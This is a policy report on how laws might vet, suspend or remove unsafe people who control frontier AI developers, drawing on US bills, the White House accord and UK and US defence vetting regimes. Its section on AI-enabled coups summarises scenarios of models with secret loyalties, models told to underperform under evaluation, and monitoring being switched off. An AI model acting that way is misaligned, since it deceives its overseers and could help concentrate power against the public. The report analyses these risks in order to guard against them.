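# Removing unsafe people from control of AI developers: how the rules are designed, enforced and undone

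## Who controls an AI developer, and what the law now says about them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones. At each, a small group decides which models to build, when to release them and how carefully to guard them. In banking, securities and defence contracting, public authorities check people with comparable power and can force some of them out. AI has almost no rules for such checks and removals, so most of what is known about how these rules work and fail comes from those older fields.

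A person who controls an AI developer can be unsafe because of their conduct, loyalties or incapacity. An executive may hide accidents from regulators, owe something to a foreign intelligence service, or be too ill to make decisions. The difference matters legally because a compromised or incapacitated executive may have committed no offence.

### The map of control

Several positions give their holders control over a frontier developer, including some outside the company. A removal rule could treat any of them as a covered position, meaning a post, shareholding or access right that lets its holder direct the developer or its models.

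| Who | What they can do | Who can ordinarily end it |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sets priorities, approves releases, hires and fires safety staff | The board |
| Directors | Appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve large deals | Whoever elects them |
| Controlling shareholder | Elects enough directors to decide who runs the company | Usually nobody inside the company |
| Non-profit parent or trust | Chooses some or all directors under the company's founding documents | Its own trustees or directors, sometimes a court |
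| Staff with access to training or weights | Can alter what a model learns, or copy it | Managers, by withdrawing access |
| Cloud companies | Run the machines that hold the models, and can cut off computing power | The developer, if its contracts let it move |
| Government bodies | Operate models on their own networks and choose the uses | Ministers and legislatures |

Control is arranged differently at each company. OpenAI has a non-profit parent, and a trust elects directors at Anthropic. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so the board has little power over him. Even a board that uses its formal power can quickly be forced to reverse its decision. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. Governments can also put pressure on a board without having legal power over it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame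 and colleagues, 2026), President Trump lobbied the directors of the chipmaker Nvidia before they reinstated its chief executive in November 2026.

An account of who controls an AI developer should include staff with access to model weights, because that access can give an engineer a kind of control that doesn't appear on an organisation chart. Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. They are stored as files, so someone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, out of the developer's sight, and can retrain it to drop its refusals. Dismissing an employee who has done this does not recover the copy.

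*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for control. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system while stopping still helps, and they must answer for any failure to do so. Outside evaluators have no control by that standard, because they can look and warn but the company still decides. The paper proposes attaching a named person to every consequential decision, someone senior enough to matter whom the company cannot replace to erase the record of responsibility. It also proposes a supervisor who can order a stop. The record would help show who was responsible for a bad decision, but the supervisor could only stop the system, not remove its owner from his job.

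### Acting on people, companies and models

Four measures apply to individuals. Vetting checks a person's fitness before appointment and at intervals afterwards. Bank regulators do this with a "fit and proper" test of honesty, competence and financial soundness. Suspension keeps a person out of a position temporarily while others establish the facts. Removal takes a person out of one position but leaves them free to take the same job at a rival. A bar keeps them out of a whole class of positions across an industry, for a fixed term or for life.

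Measures against a company or a model can leave the person responsible in control. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, while the executive who caused it can keep his job. An order halting a model leaves him free to start on the next one. But removing a reckless chief executive does not stop a dangerous model that is already running, so a government facing both problems would need powers over both people and models.

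By December 2026, US lawmakers had thought a good deal about how to halt AI models but very little about how to remove people. No AI-specific law or accord described below lets an authority remove an unfit executive, and none of the bills would either, as far as their published texts and summaries show. Under a few of the bills, individuals could go to prison, and one has wording that could keep a named person away from a named model.

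### State laws and the EU AI Act

California legislated first, with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), a Washington policy group, the act's main provisions require developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and protect whistleblowers who work for them. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this pattern as an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks, which are companies' own written accounts of how they assess and limit the most serious risks of their models.

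Illinois went further by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor to review whether they comply with their own policies, as Fortune (2026) reported while the bill awaited the governor's decision. The audits begin in 2028, and OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar earlier efforts, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026, chatbots, kids, and high-risk* (2026).

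None of these accounts describes a fitness test, a removal power or a bar on who may serve. The duties fall on the developer. The whistleblower provisions are the most relevant to individuals, but they protect employees and give no one authority over executives. They may still matter to a removal rule, because a protected employee is a likely source of the first evidence against a chief executive. The Illinois audit is of narrower use, because an auditor checking whether a company follows its policies will assess its managers only if those policies cover them.

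The EU AI Act also regulates companies and models. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", in practice the company. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The act sets no fitness test for a provider's managers. UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* points out that the act doesn't require developers to publish their security protocols, which makes it weaker on openness than California's law in that respect.

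### The White House accord

Federal policy in 2026 began with voluntary access to models. A June executive order asked developers to give the government about a month with advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework behind the order was still secret on September 9, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter urging the president to release it. ARI's blueprint for legislation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, alleges that the administration nonetheless regularly prevents releases, using criteria it has not specified. If that is right, the government already exercises informal power over models.

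On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

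The board committee is the part of the accord most relevant to removal, because directors can dismiss a chief executive. Internal teams and outside auditors would report to some of those directors, but the committee's duty after receiving the reports is less clear. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a conservative outlet's report that reproduces much of the wording, quotes a duty "to ensure any issues identified are remediated". That wording does not specify which findings would oblige the committee to act against an executive, or define independence. Where one shareholder elects the directors, the committee's members would owe their seats to the person they might need to restrain. The accord also allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

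### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill introduced in July by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In September, the legislative tracker LegiScan's entry, *US HB9925*, listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and larger developers have more duties. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

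The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor's report would have to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who implement the framework, which covers whether the right people have authority but not their honesty, loyalties or competence. Each large developer would also have to file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did so in the previous five years. A listed company would have to name only owners of 50 percent or more, though securities rules already require holders of more than 5 percent of its voting shares to report themselves. A regulator would therefore have a list of owners, but the bill gives it no grounds for objecting to any of them.

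Both the bill and ARI's blueprint would subject the people who assess AI developers to more scrutiny than the developers' chief executives. Under the bill, very large developers must retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that holds a federal licence. An applicant for a licence must prove its independence from the AI industry and set out its staff's technical qualifications. The implementing rules must include self-audits of the organisation's personnel and leadership, and it can lose its licence if it stops being independent. ARI's blueprint would restrict movement of personnel between examiners and the developers they examine, but would require developers only to name an officer responsible for the framework.

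Emergency orders are the bill's strongest power. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or its use of one, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process runs in stages:

1. On a preliminary determination, the secretary issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
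2. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the application and bears the burden of showing adequate evidence.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but filing the case does not pause the order.

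This procedure applies to models, but one designed for suspending a person would look almost the same. An order may also cover development or use "by or with respect to particular persons or categories of persons". On a plain reading, the secretary could forbid a named executive to work on or use a named model. That would still fall well short of removal, because the executive would keep his title, his shares and his authority over everything else the company does, and the secretary would have to renew the order every 90 days.

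The order would also depend on a finding of catastrophic risk, which does not suit many cases. The bill defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from an incident in which a model helps with a weapon, acts harmfully without human oversight or escapes control. A chief executive recruited by a foreign intelligence service may endanger the public long before anyone can show a risk of that kind. Theft of model weights counts separately as a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report within 72 hours. But that category covers only "unauthorized" access, and a chief executive who hands over the weights might claim to have authorised it.

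Individuals can be punished under the emergency provisions, but only for defying an order. An order binds anyone who knows of it and acts in concert with the developer, and a violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A person who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to 10 years in prison. An executive who built a dangerous model and then obeyed the order would have committed no offence under these provisions.

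A large developer could make a vetting or removal rule legally enforceable by writing it into its own published framework, because the bill requires it to comply with that framework or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The company could presumably drop the rule later, unless federal minimum requirements came to cover vetting or removal, because the bill requires only a public justification within 30 days of a significant change.

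### Bills that threaten prison, and bills that do not

The heaviest personal penalty is in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently prohibit systems that outperform humans across most intellectual tasks and create a federal department to authorise advanced models. Certain company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Sens. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). A developer is usually a company, so its executives' personal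 liability would depend on how the bill's definitions treat them.

Imprisonment is a poor substitute for removing someone from control of a company. It comes after the harm and after a trial, and a criminal sentence does not by itself take away a founder's shares. A founder with enough votes could keep choosing the directors from prison. This would be shadow control, in which someone who no longer holds a formal post in a company continues to direct it.

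The other main proposals apply to companies and models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a covered system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the government could block an unsafe release, that the company could contest the decision in court, and that no text was public in mid-September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds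 that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof of reasonable steps. Such a duty could in principle cover careless appointments, though the reporting doesn't suggest that the senators intend this.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require testing, safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the bill's enforcement power as narrow. Only the Commerce Department could act against a model on safety grounds, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The duties in the summary fall on developers and on registered outside evaluators, who would have to review each developer regularly and report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. None of these duties falls on executives personally. Anthropic has an interest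 in that outcome because a fitness test would cover its own executives.

### After the November elections

The elections of November 3 gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027, and they have promised wide investigations of AI companies. Legislation is less certain. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects bills on frontier model safety but warns that divided government leaves their scope and timing open. November's new federal proposals were mostly outlines. Trahan released a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act on November 19, but no bill text had followed by November 26. Lieu is drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill". Neither description covers who may run a developer, although an unpublished draft still could.

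Trahan's revision could still affect removal, because it would change what states are allowed to do. The July text would forbid states to impose new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. A state that required developers to have their executives approved before training models would at least risk a lawsuit under the clause, since the auditing provision also covers certification, registration and "other approval". The November outline would instead keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal one does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. If the outline becomes law, a state legislature could be the first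 to set a fitness test for the head of an AI company.

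## Deciding which positions to cover and what makes a person unfit

A legislature that wants a fitness test for the heads of AI companies has to decide first which positions the test covers and what makes someone unfit to hold one. A regulator cannot remove a person whose position the rule doesn't cover, however strong the evidence. If the grounds for unfitness are loosely worded, a government could push out executives it merely dislikes.

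### Title, ownership or function

A rule can identify the people it covers by their job title, by how much of the company they own, or by what they can do with its models. At a frontier developer, the powers that matter most are ordering a training run, releasing a model, changing the instructions that govern how it behaves, and exporting its weights.

Larkfield, an invented company, shows what each test misses. Its founder has retired from management and owns 8 percent of the shares, but they belong to a special class that carries 55 percent of the votes. The chief executive owns almost no shares but approves every training run and release. The security chief, whose title is vice-president for infrastructure, decides who can reach the weights. A contractor from an outside firm maintains the storage servers. She has no permission to copy the weights, but her administrator password would let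 her.

| Test | Founder | Chief executive | Security chief | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title: directors, chief executive and other listed officers | Missed, has no post | Covered | Missed, the list omits her title | Missed, works for another firm |
| Ownership: 10 percent of the shares | Missed, unless the test counts votes | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Function: any of the four powers | Missed, unless the test counts the power to replace those who hold them | Covered | Covered | Covered only if the test counts ability as well as permission |

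A title test is easy to apply, because it is clear who the chief executive is, but it is also easy to evade. Larkfield's chief executive could resign, become an unpaid adviser and keep approving releases, which would be shadow control.

An ownership test can cover investors who have no control as well as miss people who do. A pension fund with 12 percent of Larkfield's ordinary shares would fall under the rule although it has no say over any model, while the founder, who can replace the whole board, would not. The FRONTIER Act's disclosure rule has a similar weakness. Larkfield would have to name the founder while it was private, but once it listed its shares, it would have to name him only if the regulator counted voting power.

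A function test tracks the danger most closely, but it has to be worded to cover power that people hold indirectly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies insiders, especially senior executives, as the most significant threat to a developer's internal security. They may already have permission to use models without safeguards, or may demand it. Larkfield's chief executive has no password to the weights, but he can tell the security chief to give him one and dismiss her if she refuses. So the test should cover anyone who can obtain one of the four powers by giving an order. It should also cover anyone who can appoint or dismiss a person who holds one, which includes the founder.

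Taken literally, a function test would cover far too many people, possibly including hundreds of researchers. Forethought points out that technical staff often fine-tune models (train them further), and that any such training could produce a model that breaks the company's rules. A legislature could narrow the test to people who can use one of the powers without a second person's approval or without leaving a record. That would also give a company a reason to introduce joint approvals and logs, since each one would shorten the list of people to vet. Approval by a subordinate shouldn't count, because the chief executive can replace a subordinate who says no.

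The function test also works better than a list of titles as AI development becomes automated. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI in more and more stages of their own development work, according to the news site Infobae. Forethought expects this trend to concentrate power inside companies, because if AI systems replace researchers, perhaps only senior leaders will still have access to the best models. A legislature's list of titles, written when hundreds of engineers shared the work, would not reflect this change, but a function test would cover whoever instructs the AI systems.

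The most workable rule probably combines the tests. It would define covered positions by function, but automatically include anyone who holds one of a few listed titles or whose voting share meets a threshold, so that a regulator need not prove what a chief executive can do. Each developer would keep a register of everyone else who holds one of the powers. Disputes would then mostly concern people like the contractor. Government officials would remain a gap, because a regulator of companies would have little power to remove an official who runs a developer's models on a government network, even though a function test could cover him.

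### How an executive could use AI to seize power

The gravest reason to cover chief executives is that one of them might use AI to take over a country. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson first describes how coups work without AI. In a military coup, the plotters mainly have to persuade the rest of the army that they have already won, which is why they seize radio stations. A tenth of the army can succeed if each of the other soldiers believes that everyone else has joined the coup. In an executive coup, an elected leader dismantles the checks on his own power, often over years, as happened in Venezuela. He needs officials, judges and supporters to go along with him, and they may refuse.

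In both cases the plotters depend on other people. Forethought argues that advanced AI would end that dependence in three ways:

- A leader could replace soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone inside a developer could build systems that seem to serve their users but secretly serve him.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into computers and plan political strategy.

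At a company, the process might start with reasonable requests. A chief executive asks for unrestricted and unmonitored access to the best model, saying it will make him more productive or reduce legal risk. Employees have little power to refuse. As AI takes over the research, he directs a growing AI workforce, with no human members to object or alert the authorities, and he can hide how capable the AI has become.

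All of this is a forecast. Forethought says that each route needs AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and that the first two also need governments and armies to deploy such systems widely. History supports only part of the argument. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely faced an attempt, because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Whether that protection lasts depends on whether AI replaces the people who would refuse to take part. If it does, a removal rule would have to work early, because once an executive no longer needs his staff, neither they nor a board that relies on them for information may be able to stop him.

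Forethought's main recommendations are rules for how models behave, audits for hidden loyalties, security that holds even against senior executives, and wider access to powerful systems. None of them is a fitness test. As one reason for its approach, Forethought suggests that many people who might seize power would be opportunists who never considered it until they had the chance. Testing such people when they are appointed would find nothing, but limits on what they can do alone would still work.

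### Malevolent leaders and the limits of screening

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) starts from character instead of opportunity. It focuses on people who score very high on some of the four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive for one's own ends. Narcissism involves an inflated sense of one's importance and a need for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness, boldness and a lack of guilt. Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

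They argue that such people often want power and may be unusually good at getting it, so they could be over-represented among political and business leaders. Such people also take more risks. One who ran a project to build transformative AI would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. Advanced technology would also let him do more damage than earlier dictators could.

The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to have had dark traits, but historians may look harder for such traits in leaders who did great harm. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge this, and accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly done more damage than individual personalities. But they argue that personality must matter to some degree, because Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and caused much less harm. These leaders were autocrats, with few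 people to stop them, so the comparison applies to an AI company only if its leader is similarly free of checks, as a founder with a majority of votes may be.

Even if the argument is right, nobody has a reliable way to find these people. Most tests of dark traits are questionnaires or interviews, and an intelligent person can lie in both. Diagnosed cases are a poor guide, because a diagnosis usually follows a crime or a personal crisis, and the most dangerous people have enough self-control to avoid either. The standard psychopathy checklist partly measures impulsiveness and angry reactions, but a calculating person who keeps his temper is probably more dangerous. Former colleagues might know more, but the person being assessed may have charmed or bribed them. Experienced judges of character have also made serious mistakes. Truman, for example, believed that Stalin would stand by his agreements.

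Althaus and Baumann therefore want research into tests that people cannot manipulate, perhaps using brain imaging, and imagine using them rather like security clearances. They warn that a government could brand its opponents psychopaths, and that a test of innate traits would penalise people for something they can't change. Any test would also make errors, and when the trait is rare, it can flag more harmless people than dangerous ones. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It would flag 18 dangerous people and 98 harmless ones, so about five in six of those it excluded would be harmless. *Risks from malevolent actors*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the problem could be among the best to work on, but that the organisation knows of fewer good openings there than in its top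 priorities.

Accounts of Sam Altman show that even people who have worked with someone can disagree widely about his character. According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman is having a really weird week* (2026), reporters for the New Yorker spoke to more than 100 people, most of whom described an unrelenting drive for power. One OpenAI board member saw "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving people. Sue Yoon, a former board member, thought he was able to convince himself of his own changing sales pitches and was not a Machiavellian villain. If she is right, a rule against intentional deception might not disqualify him even if he left a board with false information. The board would have the same practical problem on either view, which is a reason to base a rule on what an executive told his overseers rather than on his motives.

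### Five grounds, from easiest to hardest to prove

Past misconduct is the easiest ground to prove, because a court or regulator has often already established it, for example through a fraud conviction or an order against running a company. But this ground can't be used against a first-time founder with a clean history, and an old offence may have little to do with running an AI company.

The next ground for unfitness is dishonesty towards overseers, which an investigator can check by comparing what an executive told the board, an auditor or a regulator with what the company's records show he knew. OpenAI's directors gave this reason for dismissing Altman in November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in The Western Journal's *Top Tech CEO Gives Anything But Straight Answer*). *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the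 New Yorker investigation, says that Ilya Sutskever, then a director, had assembled seventy pages of Slack messages to support the case. He sent them as disappearing messages, and outsiders have not been able to judge them. People on a call after the dismissal remember that when the board pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception, he said he could not change his personality. Altman says he doesn't recall this. A rule could avoid some of these difficulties by requiring executives to answer specific questions in writing and companies to keep the answers.

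A lie to overseers deserves more weight than its immediate consequences alone might justify, because boards, auditors and regulators can't use their other powers if they have false information.

Negligence about known hazards is harder to prove. The regulator has to show that the company knew of the hazard, that someone told the executive, and that a careful person in his place would have acted. Emails and minutes can often settle the first two, but experts will disagree about the third because AI has few established standards of care. The safety frameworks that states now require developers to publish would help, since an executive who overrides his own company's written limit is easier to judge than one whose company never set any. But companies could respond by writing vaguer limits.

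Foreign compromise is often hard to prove in public. A hidden payment or an undisclosed meeting may be easy to document, but its meaning may depend on intelligence that an agency won't reveal. The person may also be a victim, for instance if a foreign government is threatening his relatives. Suspending him or limiting his access will therefore often be better than finding him guilty. The rule should name specific ties and acts, because otherwise people could come under suspicion just for where they were born.

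A disposition to seize power is the hardest kind of unfitness to prove, for the same reasons that personality screening is unreliable, and it may also be the most dangerous. A legislature can partly avoid this difficulty by listing acts that would help someone take control, whatever their character. Forethought's scenarios suggest several: demanding access to a model without safeguards or monitoring, telling a model to underperform when evaluators test it, or replacing the people who review training with AI systems that answer to one person. Investigators can look for such acts in access logs and records of orders. Some have innocent explanations, so the rule might begin with a written demand to restore the safeguard and require suspension only if the executive refuses.

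Incapacity through illness doesn't fit on this scale. It involves no blame, and doctors can often establish it, but someone needs the authority to order an examination.

### Do rules about people miss the point?

Several critics think that attention to individuals is a mistake, for different reasons. Toner was one of four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. In her November interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder, reported by Infobae, she said that things are in a bad way if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that involve more people and perspectives. She also said she would of course vote the same way again, so she was not rejecting removal.

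Altman himself said in April 2026 that people shouldn't have to trust one person with every decision, according to The Western Journal. Later that year, he said at the Dreamforce conference that the world "should trust that we are going to do the right thing", as TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* (2026) reports. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of Altman, does not trust him to do so. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus suggests outside review of Altman's decisions, and asks whether anyone would want him to decide alone on releasing a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Such review would be worth having under any chief executive.

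Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a chief executive has much power to make things better. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft would resist and might well replace him with someone who would keep the money coming in. They add that if OpenAI did close, another developer would carry on. They want a globally coordinated halt that does not depend on any company's consent. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026) makes a similar argument from the left, that the industry will demand scale and speed whoever leads it.

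This is a good argument against expecting a better chief executive to solve the problem, but a weaker one against removing a dangerous chief executive. Stopping a company takes the lasting cooperation of its investors and directors, while one person may be able to hand its weights to a foreign government or switch off a model's monitoring in an afternoon. Investors who can replace a cautious chief executive also hold covered positions under any test that counts the power to dismiss. Even Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between individuals. They consider the leading executives too dishonest to make deals with, but name Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, with low confidence, as the least bad option for a government that needs a company leader's advice.

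Kate Aronoff (2026) makes a political objection in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (The New Republic). She argues that executives gain when the public debates whether they are good people instead of how to regulate their companies. Their character "doesn't really matter", she writes. She notes that they run businesses with no legal duty to serve the public, and that prosecutors could use existing laws against companies that appear to be committing crimes.

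Lawmakers have concentrated on companies and models, but if someone lies to an auditor, prosecuting the company would leave him in his post. A fitness test can cover whether he lied, which is a narrower question than whether he is a good person and one that evidence can answer.

Rules for companies also need people to carry them out. At Larkfield, a rule that two people must approve any export of weights works only if the second person is willing to refuse and can keep her job afterwards. An audit is useful only if the directors who read it are prepared to act. Forethought proposes nearly all structural remedies, but accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. It puts more hope in safeguards that no leader can cancel alone, such as government oversight and contract terms built into the technology. Such safeguards make the chief executive's character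 matter less. A legislature has most reason to test his fitness when he can still dismiss the security chief, choose the auditor and switch off the logs, because all the other safeguards then depend on his good behaviour. The legislature should also vet the security chief, because she may be the only person able to refuse him.

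## Vetting people before appointment and while they serve

Larkfield's security chief decides who can reach the model weights, so a single check before she starts work is not enough. Five years later she could be deep in debt, drinking heavily, or frightened for a brother whom a foreign government has arrested. Three existing systems for vetting people in powerful or dangerous jobs handle this problem differently. British financial regulators approve senior managers in advance. US security agencies require the heads of defence contractors to hold clearances. Every year, the US Department of Energy re-examines people who work with nuclear weapons.

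### Approval and certification in British finance

The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the banking crisis, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, run it together. Senior managers, including a bank's chief executive, need a regulator's approval before they start the job. Firms themselves must certify every year that less senior staff who could seriously harm the firm or its customers are still fit for their jobs.

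A bank that wants to appoint a chief executive takes these steps:

1. It vets the candidate itself. It obtains a criminal record check and must take reasonable steps to get references from past employers. This also applies to non-executive directors, as Brightmine's *Senior Managers and Certification Regimes*, a guide for personnel managers, points out.
2. It applies to the regulator. The application has to include a statement of responsibilities, under the FCA's *Statements of responsibilities* (2024), which sets out what the candidate will answer for.
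3. The regulator has three months to decide whether the candidate is fit and proper.
4. A regulator that intends to refuse must issue a warning notice and then a decision notice, and the case can go to a tribunal.

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator can reject a doubtful candidate more easily than it can remove him later, because the burden of proof changes once he has the job. The regulator may approve a candidate only if it is satisfied that he is fit, so the bank has to make the case for him. To withdraw approval later, the regulator has to conclude that he is unfit.

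The FCA usually decides applications on time. Its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) reports that in the latest published quarter the regulator decided 99.7 percent of them within three months and 94.7 percent within two months, the new legal limit the government wants. These figures don't show how many candidates the regulator refused, or how many applications firms withdrew after difficult questions.

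A stand-in can do a senior manager's job for months without approval. Since April 2026, a firm covering a vacancy has had 12 weeks to apply for approval, and the stand-in can carry on until the regulator decides. If the decision takes three months, the stand-in could serve for nearly half a year. A frontier developer could release a new model in that time, so a similar rule for AI would need a shorter limit or a ban on stand-ins approving releases alone.

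The statement of responsibilities would be more useful to copy. Under the FCA handbook, a firm must revise the statement immediately when a manager's responsibilities change significantly, although it can now wait up to six months before sending the new version to the regulator. An up-to-date statement makes it harder for an executive to claim, after something goes wrong, that a colleague was in charge. The regime already applies to AI inside banks. Noon (2026), in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*, explains that the regulators considered creating a separate responsibility for AI but instead confirmed that whoever runs a business area answers for the AI used there. The manager in charge of retail lending, for example, must be able to show that he took reasonable steps to oversee the lending model. The developer that built the model has no manager with this duty unless it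 is itself a financial firm.

Yearly certification has worked less well. Firms with many certified staff told the Treasury that they had to carry out thousands of individual assessments, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. Most of the named respondents were firms and trade bodies, which have an interest in cheaper rules. But the complaint is believable, because a manager who signs hundreds of certificates a year is unlikely to look hard at each one.

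The government now intends to remove certification from the statute and leave any replacement to the regulators' rules. It would also let regulators accept a notification for some senior posts, after the firm has done its own assessment. Both changes need an act of Parliament. Regulators could still intervene after an appointment and require prior approval at particular firms. A minority of respondents warned that a firm might appoint someone unsuitable under pressure from its group's headquarters. A founder who controls the votes could put the same pressure on an AI company.

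### Clearance or exclusion at US defence contractors

In American defence contracting, the company bears the penalty for having an unsuitable leader. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a contractor cannot receive classified information until a government security agency has found the whole company eligible. The company cannot apply for itself, so a government customer or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. The agency examines the company's record of lawful conduct, any foreign ownership or influence, and the people who run it.

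Three people must always hold a clearance: the senior management official (normally the chief executive), the facility security officer, and an official responsible for detecting insider threats. Investigators look at things such as foreign ties, debts, drug use and criminal records. The agency decides which other directors and executives need a clearance, and the company must formally exclude the rest from classified matters. A parallel rule for nuclear companies, *Key personnel* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the board to affirm that each excluded person does not need classified information and cannot get it. The *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2020) from DCSA, the Pentagon's security agency for contractors, includes model resolutions for excluding directors, officers and parent organisations.

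Suppose Larkfield held classified contracts and appointed a chief executive who had no clearance. While the government investigated him, the board could exclude him temporarily. It would have to record that he "can be effectively and formally excluded from access to all classified information", and a cleared employee would take over his security duties. The agency could limit how long the arrangement lasted.

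If the government then refused him a clearance, Larkfield could not make the exclusion permanent, because the senior management official has to be eligible. It would have to replace him in that position or risk losing its own eligibility. The agency could invalidate Larkfield's eligibility, which would stop it from bidding for classified work but let existing contracts continue if the customers agreed. If Larkfield still failed to comply, the agency could revoke its eligibility, and Larkfield would have to return or dispose of all its classified material.

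The company must satisfy the agency at all times, and the agency decides whether a risk to national security is acceptable. The rule doesn't give the agency a deadline, though it allows interim eligibility, and it doesn't require the number of refusals to be published. Checks continue after clearance. Under the current rules, cleared staff must report foreign travel and contacts, and the agencies must analyse those reports for possible threats (Federal Register, 2020).

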